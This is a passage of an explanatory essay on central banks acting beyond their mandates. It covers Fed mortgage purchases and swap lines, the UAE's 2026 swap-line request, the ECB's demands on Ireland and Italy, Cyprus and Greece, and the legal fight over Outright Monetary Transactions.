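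Evidence on the mortgage purchases partly supports both sides. In *How Quantitative Easing Works* (2020), Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Christopher Palmer compared mortgages small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to guarantee, which the Fed could buy once lenders had bundled them, with "jumbo" mortgages above the size limit. During the first round of purchases, interest rates fell about 0.4 percentage points more on the qualifying loans, and refinancing rose 56% more. The purchases lowered borrowing costs, as the Fed had said they would, but they did so most for the borrowers whose loans the Fed was buying, which is what Goodfriend meant by credit policy.

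The Fed could fairly answer that Congress drew this line itself when it created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and let the Fed buy only government-backed securities, but Congress had not voted to spend $500 billion on mortgages in 2008. The Fed also publicly accepted Goodfriend's principle. In March 2009, five days after raising its limit for mortgage securities to $1.25 trillion, it said in a joint statement with the Treasury that its actions should aim "not to allocate credit to narrowly-defined sectors or classes of borrowers".

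Bernanke's argument works well for commercial paper in October 2008, when a market that companies depended on was closing within days, but less well for mortgages. The Fed was probably right that its mortgage purchases would help the economy, but Goodfriend was right that the decision belonged to elected officials, who were able to make it in this case.

### How a dollar swap line works

The Fed's largest program of credit outside the United States used swap lines, in which one central bank supplies its currency to another in exchange for the other's currency. Many foreign banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy long-term dollar assets. When their lenders withdrew, these banks needed dollars that their own central banks could not create. Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines* explains that such banks may then have to sell their dollar assets, which can drive up dollar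 interest rates, including those Americans pay.

Suppose the ECB wanted $10 billion for three months when one euro was worth $1.25. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* sets out, a swap has three steps:

1. The ECB sells the Fed €8 billion and receives $10 billion.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area, on its own terms and at its own risk.
3. Three months later, the ECB returns the $10 billion with interest and takes back its €8 billion at the original exchange rate.

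If a euro-area bank fails in the meantime, the ECB takes the loss. If the euro falls to $1.10, the ECB still owes $10 billion. The Fed loses money only if the ECB does not pay. At that exchange rate, the Fed would be left with €8 billion worth $8.8 billion, a loss of $1.2 billion. A swap with a sound central bank is therefore a very safe loan, and the Fed's main decision is which central banks to trust.

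### Who received swap lines in 2008

The Fed opened its first swap lines of the crisis in December 2007, with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, let a small subcommittee approve more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, members agreed orally that lines to countries outside a group of rich ones would still need the full committee's approval.

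By the end of October 2008, the Federal Reserve had swap lines with 14 central banks: those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Denmark, the euro area, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Lending through them peaked at more than $580 billion in December, about a quarter of the Fed's assets. Most of it went to Europe. Exhibits from the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* that October show that the ECB alone had borrowed $280 billion of the $477 billion then outstanding.

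The Fed did not publish a list of the countries it turned down. Eswar Prasad's *The Dollar Trap* (2014) names Chile, the Dominican Republic, Indonesia and Peru among them. Iceland, whose three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, also asked but got nothing.

The choice of recipients was most delicate for the four emerging economies, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, each of which received a line of up to $30 billion. The Federal Reserve (2008) said these lines were meant to help "fundamentally sound and well managed economies". Its minutes show that the committee discussed which countries to include, those countries' own currency reserves, and how the lines would fit with a loan program that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was planning. Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break* (2026) reports that officials did not explicitly consider geopolitics in the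 2007 and 2008 transcripts. They discussed whether dollar shortages abroad would hurt the US economy and whether they trusted the other country's institutions.

Sahasrabuddhe (2019) cites research finding that countries where American banks had the most at stake were more likely to receive a swap line. This fits both the Fed's stated aim, since losses at American banks would have hurt the US economy, and the suspicion that the Fed was protecting those banks. The Fed chose only four emerging economies, all of them large borrowers or financial centers with fairly sound policies, so researchers cannot separate the two motives statistically.

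Whatever the Fed's motive, its choice of which countries got swap lines had effects usually associated with foreign policy. South Korea got dollars without having to change its policies, while Iceland had to accept an IMF program with conditions. Brazil and Singapore never drew on their lines, but the lines still helped by showing investors that the Fed supported them. A refusal could suggest that it did not. The officials who made these choices included presidents of regional Reserve Banks, whom no elected politician appoints.

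The elected government could not have supplied the money in time. The Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund held about $50 billion, less than a tenth of the Fed's peak lending to foreign central banks, and the Treasury had just pledged it to money market funds. The Fed had a unique tool in its ability to create dollars, but that does not explain why it also had to choose the recipients. The president could have chosen among the countries the Fed judged would repay, but might have favored allies over the countries where a dollar shortage was most dangerous.

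### The United Arab Emirates' request in 2026

The Fed let the crisis lines expire in February 2010, revived some of them that May and made five permanent in 2013. The five are with the central banks of Canada, the euro area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In April 2026, while war with Iran was disrupting Gulf trade, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) asked for a line. Fortune (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the governor of the UAE's central bank had raised the idea with Fed and Treasury officials in Washington.

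The UAE did not appear to be short of dollars. In OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026), the former Treasury official Mark Sobel argued that the UAE wanted a public signal of American support and that a Fed swap line should be "an absolute non-starter". If the UAE did need dollars, it could borrow them from the Fed against its US Treasury bonds through an existing facility. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, seemed to confirm that status was part of the appeal when he described the countries with swap lines as "an elite group" in Khaleej Times' *UAE in talks with US for currency swap line to boost trade* (2026).

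Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was receptive and told senators that many Gulf allies had made similar requests. He had a precedent for acting without the Fed, because in 2025 the Treasury had used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, by then worth about $220 billion, to offer Argentina a $20 billion line before an election there. According to the Atlantic Council, the fund had not lent to a foreign government since 2002. The elected government therefore had the legal power, the money and the speed to help the UAE without the Fed.

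Semafor pointed out that the administration could not order the Fed to open a swap line, but people disagreed about how independent the Fed should be in such matters. Nathan Sheets, who presented the 2008 proposals to the Fed's committee, told Ryser in *Fed Firm On Swap Lines, If Independent* that the Fed regards swap lines as monetary policy, "protected by its independence". Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, said at his confirmation hearing in April that the Fed was not owed the "special deference" on international finance that it receives on interest rates.

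Sheets's view suits 2008, when the dollar shortage was pushing up the interest rates that the Fed was trying to control. It would not justify a swap line for the UAE, which posed no such threat. Warsh's position is harder to assess. Elected officials should decide foreign policy, but giving them influence over swap lines would also give them access to money that Congress has not approved. *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (Bove, 2026) reports that researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, would leave politically motivated lines to the Treasury and its limited fund. They think the Fed's independence is compromised if the Treasury can "commandeer the Fed's balance sheet".

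The two governments had reached no deal by June 16, 2026, according to Bove. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, updated on October 26, cites Argentina's line as its example of US Treasury support and does not mention one for the UAE there. The request therefore seems to have produced no swap line from either the Fed or the Treasury.

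## The European Central Bank's demands on Ireland and Italy, 2010–2011

The Fed had asked for no policy changes in return for South Korea's swap line, but the ECB asked for major commitments from euro-area governments. In November 2010 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Ireland that emergency loans to Irish banks would continue only if the government applied for a bailout. In August 2011 he sent Italy a list of reforms, and three days later the ECB began buying Italian government bonds. Making support depend on the recipient's policy commitments is called conditionality. It is normal practice at the IMF, but the ECB's treaty did not clearly give the ECB this role.

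### Emergency liquidity assistance

Commercial banks in the euro area normally borrow from the Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks. They must pledge collateral from an approved list. The central banks share any losses on these loans. A bank that runs out of approved collateral can ask its national central bank for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), a loan against other assets. The national central bank bears the risk of this loan.

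Trichet's successor, Mario Draghi, explained the legal position in a letter to a member of the European Parliament (Draghi, 2015). National central banks are responsible for granting ELA, which is for solvent institutions with temporary liquidity problems. But under Article 14.4 of the ECB's statute, the Governing Council, made up of the ECB's executive board and the heads of the national central banks, can vote by two-thirds of the votes cast to restrict ELA that interferes with the Eurosystem's objectives. This is legally a power to object, although Trichet wrote to Ireland as though each increase needed the council's authorisation.

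Suppose depositors withdraw €10 billion from a bank that has enough approved collateral to borrow €4 billion. It needs the other €6 billion in ELA. If the Governing Council objects, the bank cannot pay all its depositors, and the government must find €6 billion, limit withdrawals or let the bank fail. A country with its own currency could have its central bank create the money, but a euro-area country needed the ECB's consent. The ECB therefore controlled a unique tool, and the only fallback under elected control was a loan from other governments.

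### Ireland's banks in 2010

Irish banks had lent heavily to property developers with money borrowed from foreign investors. In September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed almost all the banks' debts for two years. This was a commitment of about €440 billion, according to a government memorandum in the Houses of the Oireachtas' *Report of the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis* (2016). Many of the guaranteed bonds came due by September 2010. The banks could not find new lenders, so they borrowed from central banks.

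The European Central Bank's *Irish letters* (2014) puts Eurosystem lending to Irish banks, including emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), at about €90 billion in January 2010 and €140 billion by November. The November figure was about 85% of Irish GDP and a quarter of the ECB's total lending, while Ireland's share of the ECB's capital was about 1%.

Some of the emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) came close to monetary financing. *The ECB and Financial Assistance Programmes* (Whelan, 2015), a study for the European Parliament by the University College Dublin economist Karl Whelan, describes how this worked. The Irish government could not borrow enough to rescue Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide, the two weakest lenders, so it gave them promissory notes, IOUs payable over many years. By the end of 2010 the notes came to €31 billion. The banks pledged them to the Central Bank of Ireland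 and received newly created euros. Until it paid off the notes, the government was in effect financing a bank rescue with central bank money, so the ECB had good reason to worry.

On October 15 Trichet warned Ireland's finance minister, Brian Lenihan, that this lending "should not be taken for granted as a long-term solution". He said future decisions on it would have to take account of Ireland's progress on its budget, structural reforms and banks. Two weeks later European leaders backed a plan to make private investors share the losses in future bailouts, and by early November the interest rate on Ireland's ten-year bonds had risen above 7%.

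Trichet's pressure became explicit on November 12. Collins reports in *Lenihan told no way out but bailout* that Lenihan telephoned Trichet that morning and found him far blunter than in his letters. Patrick Honohan, the governor of Ireland's central bank, later testified that this was the day the ECB first formally told Ireland it should apply for a bailout. The government publicly denied that it was in talks. Honohan said on the radio on November 18 that he expected Ireland to accept a loan. Whelan argues that the letter Trichet sent the next day put in writing a demand that was already a week old.

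### The four conditions

In the letter of November 19, Trichet (2010) told Lenihan that the Governing Council had approved more ELA the day before. It would authorise further loans only if the government committed itself in writing to four things:

1. Ireland would ask the Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the euro area, for financial support.
2. The request would include a commitment to "decisive actions" on the budget, structural reforms and the banks, agreed with the European Commission, the IMF and the ECB.
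3. Banks that needed capital would get it, paid for with international loans and Ireland's own cash reserves.
4. The government would fully guarantee repayment of the ELA, so that the Central Bank of Ireland would receive immediate compensation if a bank missed a payment.

Trichet wanted a response before markets opened the following week. Lenihan replied on Sunday, November 21, that the government had decided that day to seek help. He called it a "grave and serious decision" and said Trichet's recent communications had informed it. He accepted the commitments on the budget, reforms and bank capital, and wrote that guarantees for the ELA were already in place. He sent the formal applications the same day.

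A week later the government announced a package of €85 billion, with up to €50 billion for the state and up to €35 billion for the banks. European lenders and the IMF would provide €67.5 billion. The other €17.5 billion would come from Ireland's pension reserve fund and other cash, in line with Trichet's third condition.

### Whether Ireland had a choice

When the ECB published the letters in 2014, it defended its conduct. It argued that its rules required adequate collateral and solvent borrowers, and that Ireland had to ask for official support because it had lost access to the bond market. Draghi added that the decision to apply was "taken solely by the Irish authorities".

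The argument about market access is strong. Even Whelan, one of the ECB's main critics, thinks it was right about the banks and that Ireland was heading for a bailout anyway. As evidence, he points out that Ireland could not return to the bond market even after its banks had stabilised. But Lenihan told parliament that the state had enough money until the middle of 2011. The government could have waited for months if its banks had not needed ELA, so the ECB determined when Ireland applied for a bailout.

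Draghi's claim is only formally true. Ireland could have refused, but its banks might then have been unable to pay their depositors. The Irish Times' *Why Ireland had no alternative but to seek a bailout* raises the possibility that the threat was idle, since the ECB presumably wanted to avoid an Irish banking collapse at all costs. Whelan thinks the ECB's later conduct in Cyprus and Greece makes the threat credible. Lenihan could not have tested it without risking the whole banking system.

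The solvency rule is a weaker defence. Whelan notes that the Governing Council had let Anglo Irish Bank's ELA grow while the bank was becoming more insolvent every month. The council also approved more ELA one day before Trichet's letter. A binding rule would have required it to stop the loans much earlier. In practice the council chose when to invoke the rule, and it did so when it wanted Ireland to apply for financial support.

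Draghi presented all four conditions as ways to keep the banks solvent. This is reasonable for the first, third and fourth, which would bring in capital or protect the loans, but the second went further. The ECB had some reason to care about the Irish budget, because the Irish state had issued or guaranteed much of the banks' collateral. That reason hardly applies to structural reforms, which in Ireland's recovery plan included cutting the minimum wage by €1 an hour. Whelan argues that the ECB should have judged each bank on its merits, and he doubts that the European treaties let it monitor national budgets. Michael McGrath, an opposition politician whose party had been in government in 2010, told the BBC (*ECB publishes secret Irish bailout letters*) that the ECB had "strayed into areas of policy" that belonged to elected politicians.

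Other European governments had the money and legal power to lend to Ireland, and they agreed to do so within a week of the request. Ireland therefore does not fit the usual explanation that central banks step in because nobody else can act. The Irish government had been unwilling to ask, and the ECB used its control of ELA to make this elected government request a loan from the others, partly because the ECB wanted to reduce its own lending. Its lending to Irish banks still rose at first, reaching almost €160 billion by February 2011.

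### The bondholders

The ECB also influenced who would pay for the banks' losses. According to Whelan, the Irish government and the IMF wanted to impose losses on unguaranteed senior bonds at Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide. Senior bondholders are among the last investors to lose money when a bank fails. The ECB insisted on full repayment. Lenihan told parliament that the ECB and the Commission were unanimous that "no Programme would be possible" unless senior bondholders were repaid in full. Neither Trichet's November letter nor the published programme contained this condition.

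Irish voters elected a new government in early 2011, but the ECB's position did not change. The new finance minister, Michael Noonan, later testified that he had planned to announce losses for some bondholders that March and dropped the plan after Trichet intervened. Noonan said Trichet had warned of "a bomb going off in Dublin".

Draghi gave several reasons for the ECB's position. Irish law ranked senior bonds equally with deposits, so bondholders could have sued if they alone took losses. Investors might also have fled other Irish banks. Imposing the losses in 2011 would likely have saved only about €1.75 billion. Whelan cites an estimate of about €4 billion for late 2010, but he agrees that the sum was small beside the cost of recapitalising the banks, which reached 40% of GDP. The ECB therefore should not be blamed for most of that cost. The Irish government had taken on far more with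 its 2008 guarantee, which it gave without any threat from the ECB.

The episode is still one of the clearest cases of mandate expansion in the crisis. Ireland's elected government wanted private investors to bear a loss, and the ECB stopped it. The ECB may have been right about the danger, but it was deciding whether taxpayers or investors would pay. Whelan would leave such decisions to finance ministers or heads of government, with the ECB advising them. He also says that if Ireland had to repay its banks' creditors to protect the rest of Europe, there was a case for Europe to share the cost.

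### The troika

The ECB helped negotiate and monitor Ireland's programme as a member of the "troika", with the Commission and the IMF. According to the European Parliament's *Enquiry report on the role and operations of the Troika*, the arrangement grew out of a decision by euro-area leaders in March 2010 to lend to Greece. It later operated in Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus.

The ECB's role was odd because, unlike the IMF and the European lenders, it lent nothing to the Irish government under the programme. Draghi described the ECB as an adviser with no power to decide, but Whelan understands that it was very active in setting budget targets. Ireland had to make €6 billion of cuts and tax rises in 2011, during a deep recession, and Whelan believes the ECB initially wanted an even faster start. One explanation he mentions for the ECB's active role is that the Commission had too few qualified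 staff, while the ECB had many economists. A government would also find it hard to ignore an adviser that could cut off lending to its banks.

In March 2014 the European Parliament adopted a resolution criticising the troika by 448 votes to 140, with 27 abstentions. The inquiry behind it found a potential conflict of interest between the ECB's role as "technical advisor" and its position as a creditor of the four countries. The inquiry recommended that the ECB attend only as a "silent observer", according to EU Reporter. In a study requested by a committee of the Parliament, Whelan recommended that the ECB stop designing or monitoring budget and reform conditions.

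These reviews could not compel the ECB to change. The ECB also declined to take part in the Irish parliament's inquiry into the banking crisis, saying it was accountable to the European Parliament. In the letter explaining this refusal, Draghi pointed out that the ECB could not take instructions from the European Parliament either.

### The letter to Italy

Italy's problem was its government's own debt, and the ECB's tool was the Securities Markets Programme, through which it bought government bonds from investors between 2010 and 2012. The purchases raised the bonds' prices, which lowered the interest rates governments had to pay. The ECB justified the programme as monetary policy, on much the same grounds as Bernanke had given for the Fed's lending in frozen markets.

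On August 4, 2011, the ECB resumed purchases after a break of several months, but it bought only Portuguese and Irish bonds, according to Agence Europe's *ECB buys up state bonds on market* (2011). The Governing Council discussed Italy the same day. On August 5 Trichet and Draghi, who was then governor of the Bank of Italy, wrote to Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi. They called these measures, among others, "essential":

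- **Labour law:** Italy should let individual firms reach their own agreements on wages and working conditions. It should review the rules on hiring and dismissal while setting up unemployment insurance.
- **Public services:** It should fully liberalise local public services and the professions, with large-scale privatisation.
- **The budget:** It should balance its budget in 2013 instead of 2014, mainly by cutting spending. It should consider cutting the cost of public employees, "if necessary, by reducing wages". It could also tighten pension rules and raise the retirement age for women in private firms.

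In the letter (European Central Bank, 2011), Trichet and Draghi also called on the government to pass these measures by decree-law, which takes effect at once, and on parliament to ratify them by the end of September. They suggested a constitutional amendment on the budget and urged Italy to abolish or merge some layers of local government, such as the provinces.

Berlusconi's government announced new budget measures on August 5. On Sunday, August 7, the ECB welcomed the plans of Italy and Spain and said it would "actively implement" its bond programme. It began buying both countries' bonds the next day, as Sage and Vinocur (2011) reported in *Trichet says ECB in secondary bond market to stay*. On August 13 the Italian cabinet approved a decree that brought the target date for a balanced budget forward to 2013. Marro wrote in *La lettera della Bce che cambiò l'Italia* that the ECB had in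 effect dictated the decree.

### Whether there was a bargain

Trichet and Draghi did not offer to buy bonds in their letter. According to MNI, the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which published the leaked text in September, found not even a "minimal signal" of such an offer. In *Interview with Il Sole 24 Ore*, Romano (2011) asked whether the ECB had bought bonds in exchange for reforms, and Trichet answered, "No. There was no negotiation."

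The timing casts some doubt on this denial but does not disprove it. Investors were selling Italian bonds, and the ECB could have sent the letter and bought the bonds as separate responses to the same panic. The ECB's own words are better evidence of a link. The European Central Bank's *Statement by the President of the ECB* (2011), issued on August 7, begins by welcoming the two governments' plans and ends by announcing the bond purchases "on the basis of the above assessments". In November Yves Mersch, a member of the Governing Council, said the council had discussed ending the purchases if Italy did not adopt the promised reforms, according to City A.M.'s *ECB could stop buying Italy's bonds*.

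The ECB's purchases of Italian bonds probably depended on Italian commitments, at least at the start. Trichet may well have been right that nobody negotiated, but Berlusconi knew what the ECB wanted and could see that it was buying other countries' bonds and not Italy's. The ECB openly attached conditions to its 2012 promise to buy government bonds.

The ECB had less leverage over Italy than over Ireland. The BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* reports that the Italian parliament passed a €60 billion austerity package in September 2011, but that the government carried out other demands, including the pay and pension reforms, only partly or not at all. The ECB still kept buying Italian bonds, since a collapse in their price would have threatened the whole euro area. At the end of 2012 it held Italian bonds with a face value of €102.8 billion, nearly half of the programme's total, according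 to the European Central Bank (2013). The purchases did not keep Italy's borrowing costs down for long. In late September 2011 Italy paid 5.86% on ten-year bonds, up from 5.22% a month earlier.

The usual explanation fits the purchases well, because the elected governments' alternative was too slow. European leaders had agreed in July to let their bailout fund buy bonds from investors, but the member states had not finished ratifying the change. According to Bianchi (2014), Trichet told the European Parliament in 2014 that the purchases had prevented a much worse crisis in Italy and Spain.

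This does not explain the demands for reform. Italy's parliament had the legal power and the time to make the changes to labour law that the ECB wanted, but had not chosen to. Buying bonds without conditions might have rewarded Italy for putting off hard decisions, while putting taxpayers in other countries at risk. That is a good argument for conditions on the budget, but it does not show why a central bank should set them, and it is a poor argument for demanding changes to how Italian firms dismiss workers.

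### Cyprus and Greece

The ECB used ELA in a similar way twice more. Laiki Bank in Cyprus had relied on it since October 2011. In March 2013 the Cypriot parliament rejected a rescue plan agreed with the euro area's finance ministers. On March 21 the ECB announced that ELA would continue at its current level only until the following Monday, unless Cyprus had a programme with the EU and the IMF "that would ensure the solvency of the concerned banks". Cyprus reached a deal by the deadline.

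The Central Bank of Cyprus later said that the country's two troubled banks had stopped counting as solvent for ELA when parliament rejected the first rescue plan, according to Financial Mirror's *ELA plays stabilizing role and prevents disorderly default of the state* (2013). This makes sense, because the banks needed the capital that a rescue would bring. It also meant that legislators who voted against a rescue were voting to cut the banks off from ELA. The ECB had made much the same threat to Ireland, but it threatened Cyprus in a press release. Whelan notes that the ECB had protected bondholders in Ireland, but by 2013 was comfortable with imposing large losses on depositors in Cyprus.

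In June 2015 the Greek government called a referendum on its creditors' terms, shortly before its existing programme was due to expire. On June 28 the ECB froze emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) at its current level instead of withdrawing it. Depositors were still taking their money out, so Greece had to close its banks and limit withdrawals. Voters rejected the terms on July 5. The next day the ECB kept the ELA limit in place and adjusted the discounts it applied to the banks' collateral, on the grounds that the government's finances affected the collateral's value. A week later the Greek government agreed to seek a new programme.

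ECB officials said their rules had forced them to limit the loans, which Whelan calls "simply untrue". The ECB supervised the large Greek banks and had judged them solvent in late 2014. The banks later needed €14 billion of new capital, but Whelan blames most of this on the crisis that followed the freeze. In his view, the ECB could have promised to support the banks as long as they stayed solvent, while European governments stood ready to provide capital through their bailout fund. He thinks those governments chose not to because the limit on ELA was "perhaps the key bargaining chip" in their negotiations with Greece.

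## The 2012 promise to buy government bonds, and the court cases over it

The ECB's bond purchases of 2011 brought Italy only brief relief. In the summer of 2012, the ECB promised to buy the bonds of troubled governments without a preset limit, provided that other governments had first agreed to a rescue programme. Bond prices recovered without the ECB ever buying any bonds under the promise. The promise still led to years of litigation over the limits of a central bank's powers.

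### How a government can face a run

Governments rarely pay off their debts. They borrow again as old bonds come due, so the main concern is whether the debt grows faster than the economy. A country with a GDP of €100 billion and a debt of €120 billion has a debt ratio of 120%, about Italy's level in 2011. If its GDP grows by 2% in a year, including inflation, to €102 billion, its debt can grow to €122.4 billion without raising the ratio.

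At an interest rate of 3%, interest adds €3.6 billion and takes the debt to €123.6 billion. The government must therefore collect €1.2 billion more than it spends on everything except interest, a surplus of about 1.2% of GDP. At 7%, interest adds €8.4 billion, and the surplus has to be €6 billion, or 5.9% of GDP. In general:

s = d(i − g)/(1 + g)

Here s is the surplus before interest and d is the debt, both as shares of GDP; i is the interest rate and g is the growth rate.

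Investors' expectations about a government's debt can be self-fulfilling. If investors trust the government, they lend at 3%, and it can manage the small surplus it needs. If they fear a default, they demand 7%, and the government needs a surplus of 5.9%. Few democracies have kept up a surplus that large for long, so default becomes likely and the fear looks justified, even though the government's own policies are the same in both cases. The government is in a similar position to a bank in a panic, whose solvency depends partly on whether the central bank lends.

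A run on a government is usually slower, because the higher rate applies only to new borrowing. If a seventh of the debt comes due each year, a jump from 3% to 7% raises the average rate to about 3.6% in the first year and the required surplus to about 1.8% of GDP. The greater danger is that investors stop lending altogether. The government would then have to find about €17 billion within the year, or 17% of GDP.

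Italy and Spain could not create the euros they would need to repay their bonds. Investors also worried that either country might leave the euro and repay its bonds in a weaker currency. An investor who sees a 5% chance of this within a year, and expects the new currency to lose 40% of its value, will want about two percentage points of extra interest. Higher interest rates make leaving more likely, which can increase the fear further.

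### The evidence for a self-fulfilling run

In *Introductory statement by the ECB in the proceedings before the Federal Constitutional Court* (2013), Jörg Asmussen, a member of the ECB's executive board, set out the ECB's evidence that such a run was under way. In July 2012 the interest rate on two-year bonds peaked at 6.6% for Spain and 5.1% for Italy, while the ECB's main lending rate was 0.75%. Rates had risen quickly that year, but the two economies had not worsened to the same degree. The ECB's models could not explain up to two percentage points of the gap between these rates and the rate on German two-year bonds. Spanish banks were also struggling to borrow, selling at most €0.5 billion of new bonds between April and July while €36 billion of their old ones came due.

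Bocola and Dovis (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, concluded that self-fulfilling panic played only a limited role in Italy between 2008 and 2012. They based this on how long Italy chose to borrow for. In their model, a government that fears a run has good reason to borrow for longer periods, so that less debt comes due at once, whereas ordinary doubts about its finances lead it to borrow for shorter ones.

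Their estimate covers five years and the ECB's covers the worst month, so both could be roughly right. But the ECB's figure depends on a model of what interest rates should have been, and nobody can observe that directly. The ECB's president, Mario Draghi, accepted that part of the high rates reflected the countries' own "policy mistakes".

### From the London speech to the September terms

On July 26, 2012, Draghi told an investment conference in London that "within our mandate" the ECB was ready "to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". Draghi (2012), in *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, also made the legal argument that if fear of a break-up pushed up a government's interest rate and stopped the ECB's own rate from affecting that country's economy, lowering the government's rate was part of the ECB's job.

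The ECB published the details on September 6 in *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012). Under Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), the ECB and the national central banks could buy a government's bonds from investors. They would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run, and the ECB set no limit in advance on the amount.

The ECB also said it would accept the same treatment as other creditors if a government defaulted. Suppose investors hold €60 billion of a country's bonds, the ECB holds €40 billion, and a default leaves €60 billion to share out. Under equal treatment, everyone gets 60 cents on the euro. If the ECB had to be repaid first, it would take its full €40 billion and leave the investors with €20 billion, or 33 cents on the euro. Each ECB purchase would then have made the remaining bonds riskier, which might have driven investors away.

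The ECB would withdraw a euro from the banking system for every euro it spent on bonds. This addressed the fear of inflation, but it made OMT look less like ordinary monetary policy and more like what Marvin Goodfriend called credit policy.

### The governments' veto

The most important condition was that the country must first have a programme with the euro area's rescue fund. Governments were then replacing their temporary fund, the European Financial Stability Facility, with a permanent one, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). The programme could be a full bailout or a precautionary credit line. Either way, the country had to commit to economic policies, and the fund had to be able to buy bonds directly from the country, which the ECB could not do.

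A country needed the consent of the other euro-area governments to get such a programme. The ESM normally grants aid by unanimous agreement. Its emergency procedure requires 85% of the votes, so Germany, France or Italy can block aid alone. The Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, must also approve. In *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012), Draghi said the main difference from earlier purchases was that the other governments "have to vote in favour" of the fund's help. When a reporter asked whether OMT would be ready in time for Spain's large refinancing in October, Draghi said this was now up to Spain and the other governments.

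The governments could therefore stop OMT but not start it, because the ECB's Governing Council kept full discretion over whether to buy bonds once a programme was in place. In 2011, the ECB had written Italy's list of reforms itself. It partly retreated from that role under OMT, leaving governments, the European Commission and the IMF to settle the terms.

Another reporter immediately noticed a logical flaw in the arrangement. If the purchases were needed to make monetary policy work, stopping them because a country had broken a promise about its budget would presumably make monetary policy work even worse there. Draghi answered that buying bonds would not succeed unless governments also corrected the policies that had caused the trouble, and that without conditions the ECB would lose its independence. This is sensible economics, but it also suggests that the ECB did not regard the problem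 as purely monetary.

### What the promise did to interest rates

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, used high-frequency market data to measure how bond prices responded to the ECB's announcements. They found that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year rates by about two percentage points and left German and French rates unchanged. In the debt example, a lasting fall of that size in the interest rate on the whole debt would reduce the required surplus by about 2.4% of GDP.

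Bond markets stayed calm. According to Asmussen, the gap between Spanish and German ten-year rates fell from more than six percentage points in July 2012 to just under three in May 2013, and the Italian gap halved. He partly credited the countries' reforms. No government ever asked for a programme to qualify for OMT, and the ECB never bought a bond under OMT.

It is less clear that the promise worked for the reason the ECB gave. *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2017) examines the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese government bond rates after the announcements of OMT and of the ECB's earlier purchases. It attributes only 13% of the fall to less fear of a country leaving the euro, 37% to less fear of default, and 50% to the easing of a market in which too few investors were willing to trade. Prices of bonds that the same governments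 had issued in dollars helped isolate the fear of default, because those bonds could default but would stay in dollars if the country left the euro. Prices of corporate bonds and of insurance against corporate default helped isolate the fear of a euro exit.

These shares combine the two programmes, and the earlier one began in 2010, before many investors took a break-up seriously, so the share for OMT alone may have been higher. The study is still a problem for the ECB's legal case, which relied heavily on fear of a break-up. But Beck reports, in a summary for the journal that published the study, that the policy's estimated benefits substantially exceeded its costs, even when the researchers counted the whole rise in the value of the troubled countries' bonds as a future transfer from taxpayers.

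### The Bundesbank's objections

Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was the only member of the Governing Council to vote against OMT, though Draghi would not name the dissenter. The fullest case against OMT is the Deutsche Bundesbank's *Statement to the Federal Constitutional Court* (2012), which it sent to Germany's highest court that December.

The Bundesbank argued that nobody can tell during a crisis how much of an interest rate reflects panic and how much reflects real risk. The answer depends on the model, so a central bank can choose assumptions that justify whatever it wants to do. The Bundesbank also argued that the fear of a break-up was not necessarily irrational, because a country's voters could decide to leave the euro, and that it was not the central bank's role to guarantee that they wouldn't.

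It also objected to how OMT would share losses. When the Fed buys US government bonds, the same taxpayers back both the bonds and the central bank. Under OMT, a default by Spain could have cost taxpayers in Finland or Germany. Weidmann (2012), in *There is no point in trying to dress up the facts*, said that only parliaments may spread such risks among taxpayers, and that the rescue funds were "the right tools for the job".

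The Bundesbank doubted that the ECB would stop buying when a country broke its commitments, and it had a recent example. In August 2012 other governments were withholding aid from Greece because it had not met their conditions. Greece sold short-term bills instead, probably mostly to Greek banks. The banks had little cash, but the ECB and the national central banks had just agreed to accept more of these bills as collateral, so the banks could buy them and immediately borrow against them from the Greek central bank. Central bank money thus replaced the aid that elected governments were withholding.

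The Bundesbank's most interesting argument was that if politicians expect the central bank to step in, they can avoid decisions that would lose them votes, which makes it true that only the central bank can act. "The lack of alternatives to central bank action thus becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy," it wrote.

Asmussen replied for the ECB at a hearing in June 2013. He argued that the ECB would target only the unjustified part of a country's interest rate, and that countries would remain under pressure to reform because they needed a programme. The ECB and the national central banks had €56.5 billion in provisions and €76.6 billion in reserves to cover losses, and they could offset any further loss against later profits. He said the ECB had neither the power nor the wish to replace elected governments.

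Asmussen also had to make the promise sound smaller in court than it had in the markets. He defended the word "unlimited" as a signal investors had needed to hear, then told the judges that OMT was "effectively limited" because the supply of bonds with one to three years left to maturity was finite. The two statements are compatible, since a central bank can set no limit on its purchases and still run out of eligible bonds, but the promise worked because investors heard the word "unlimited".

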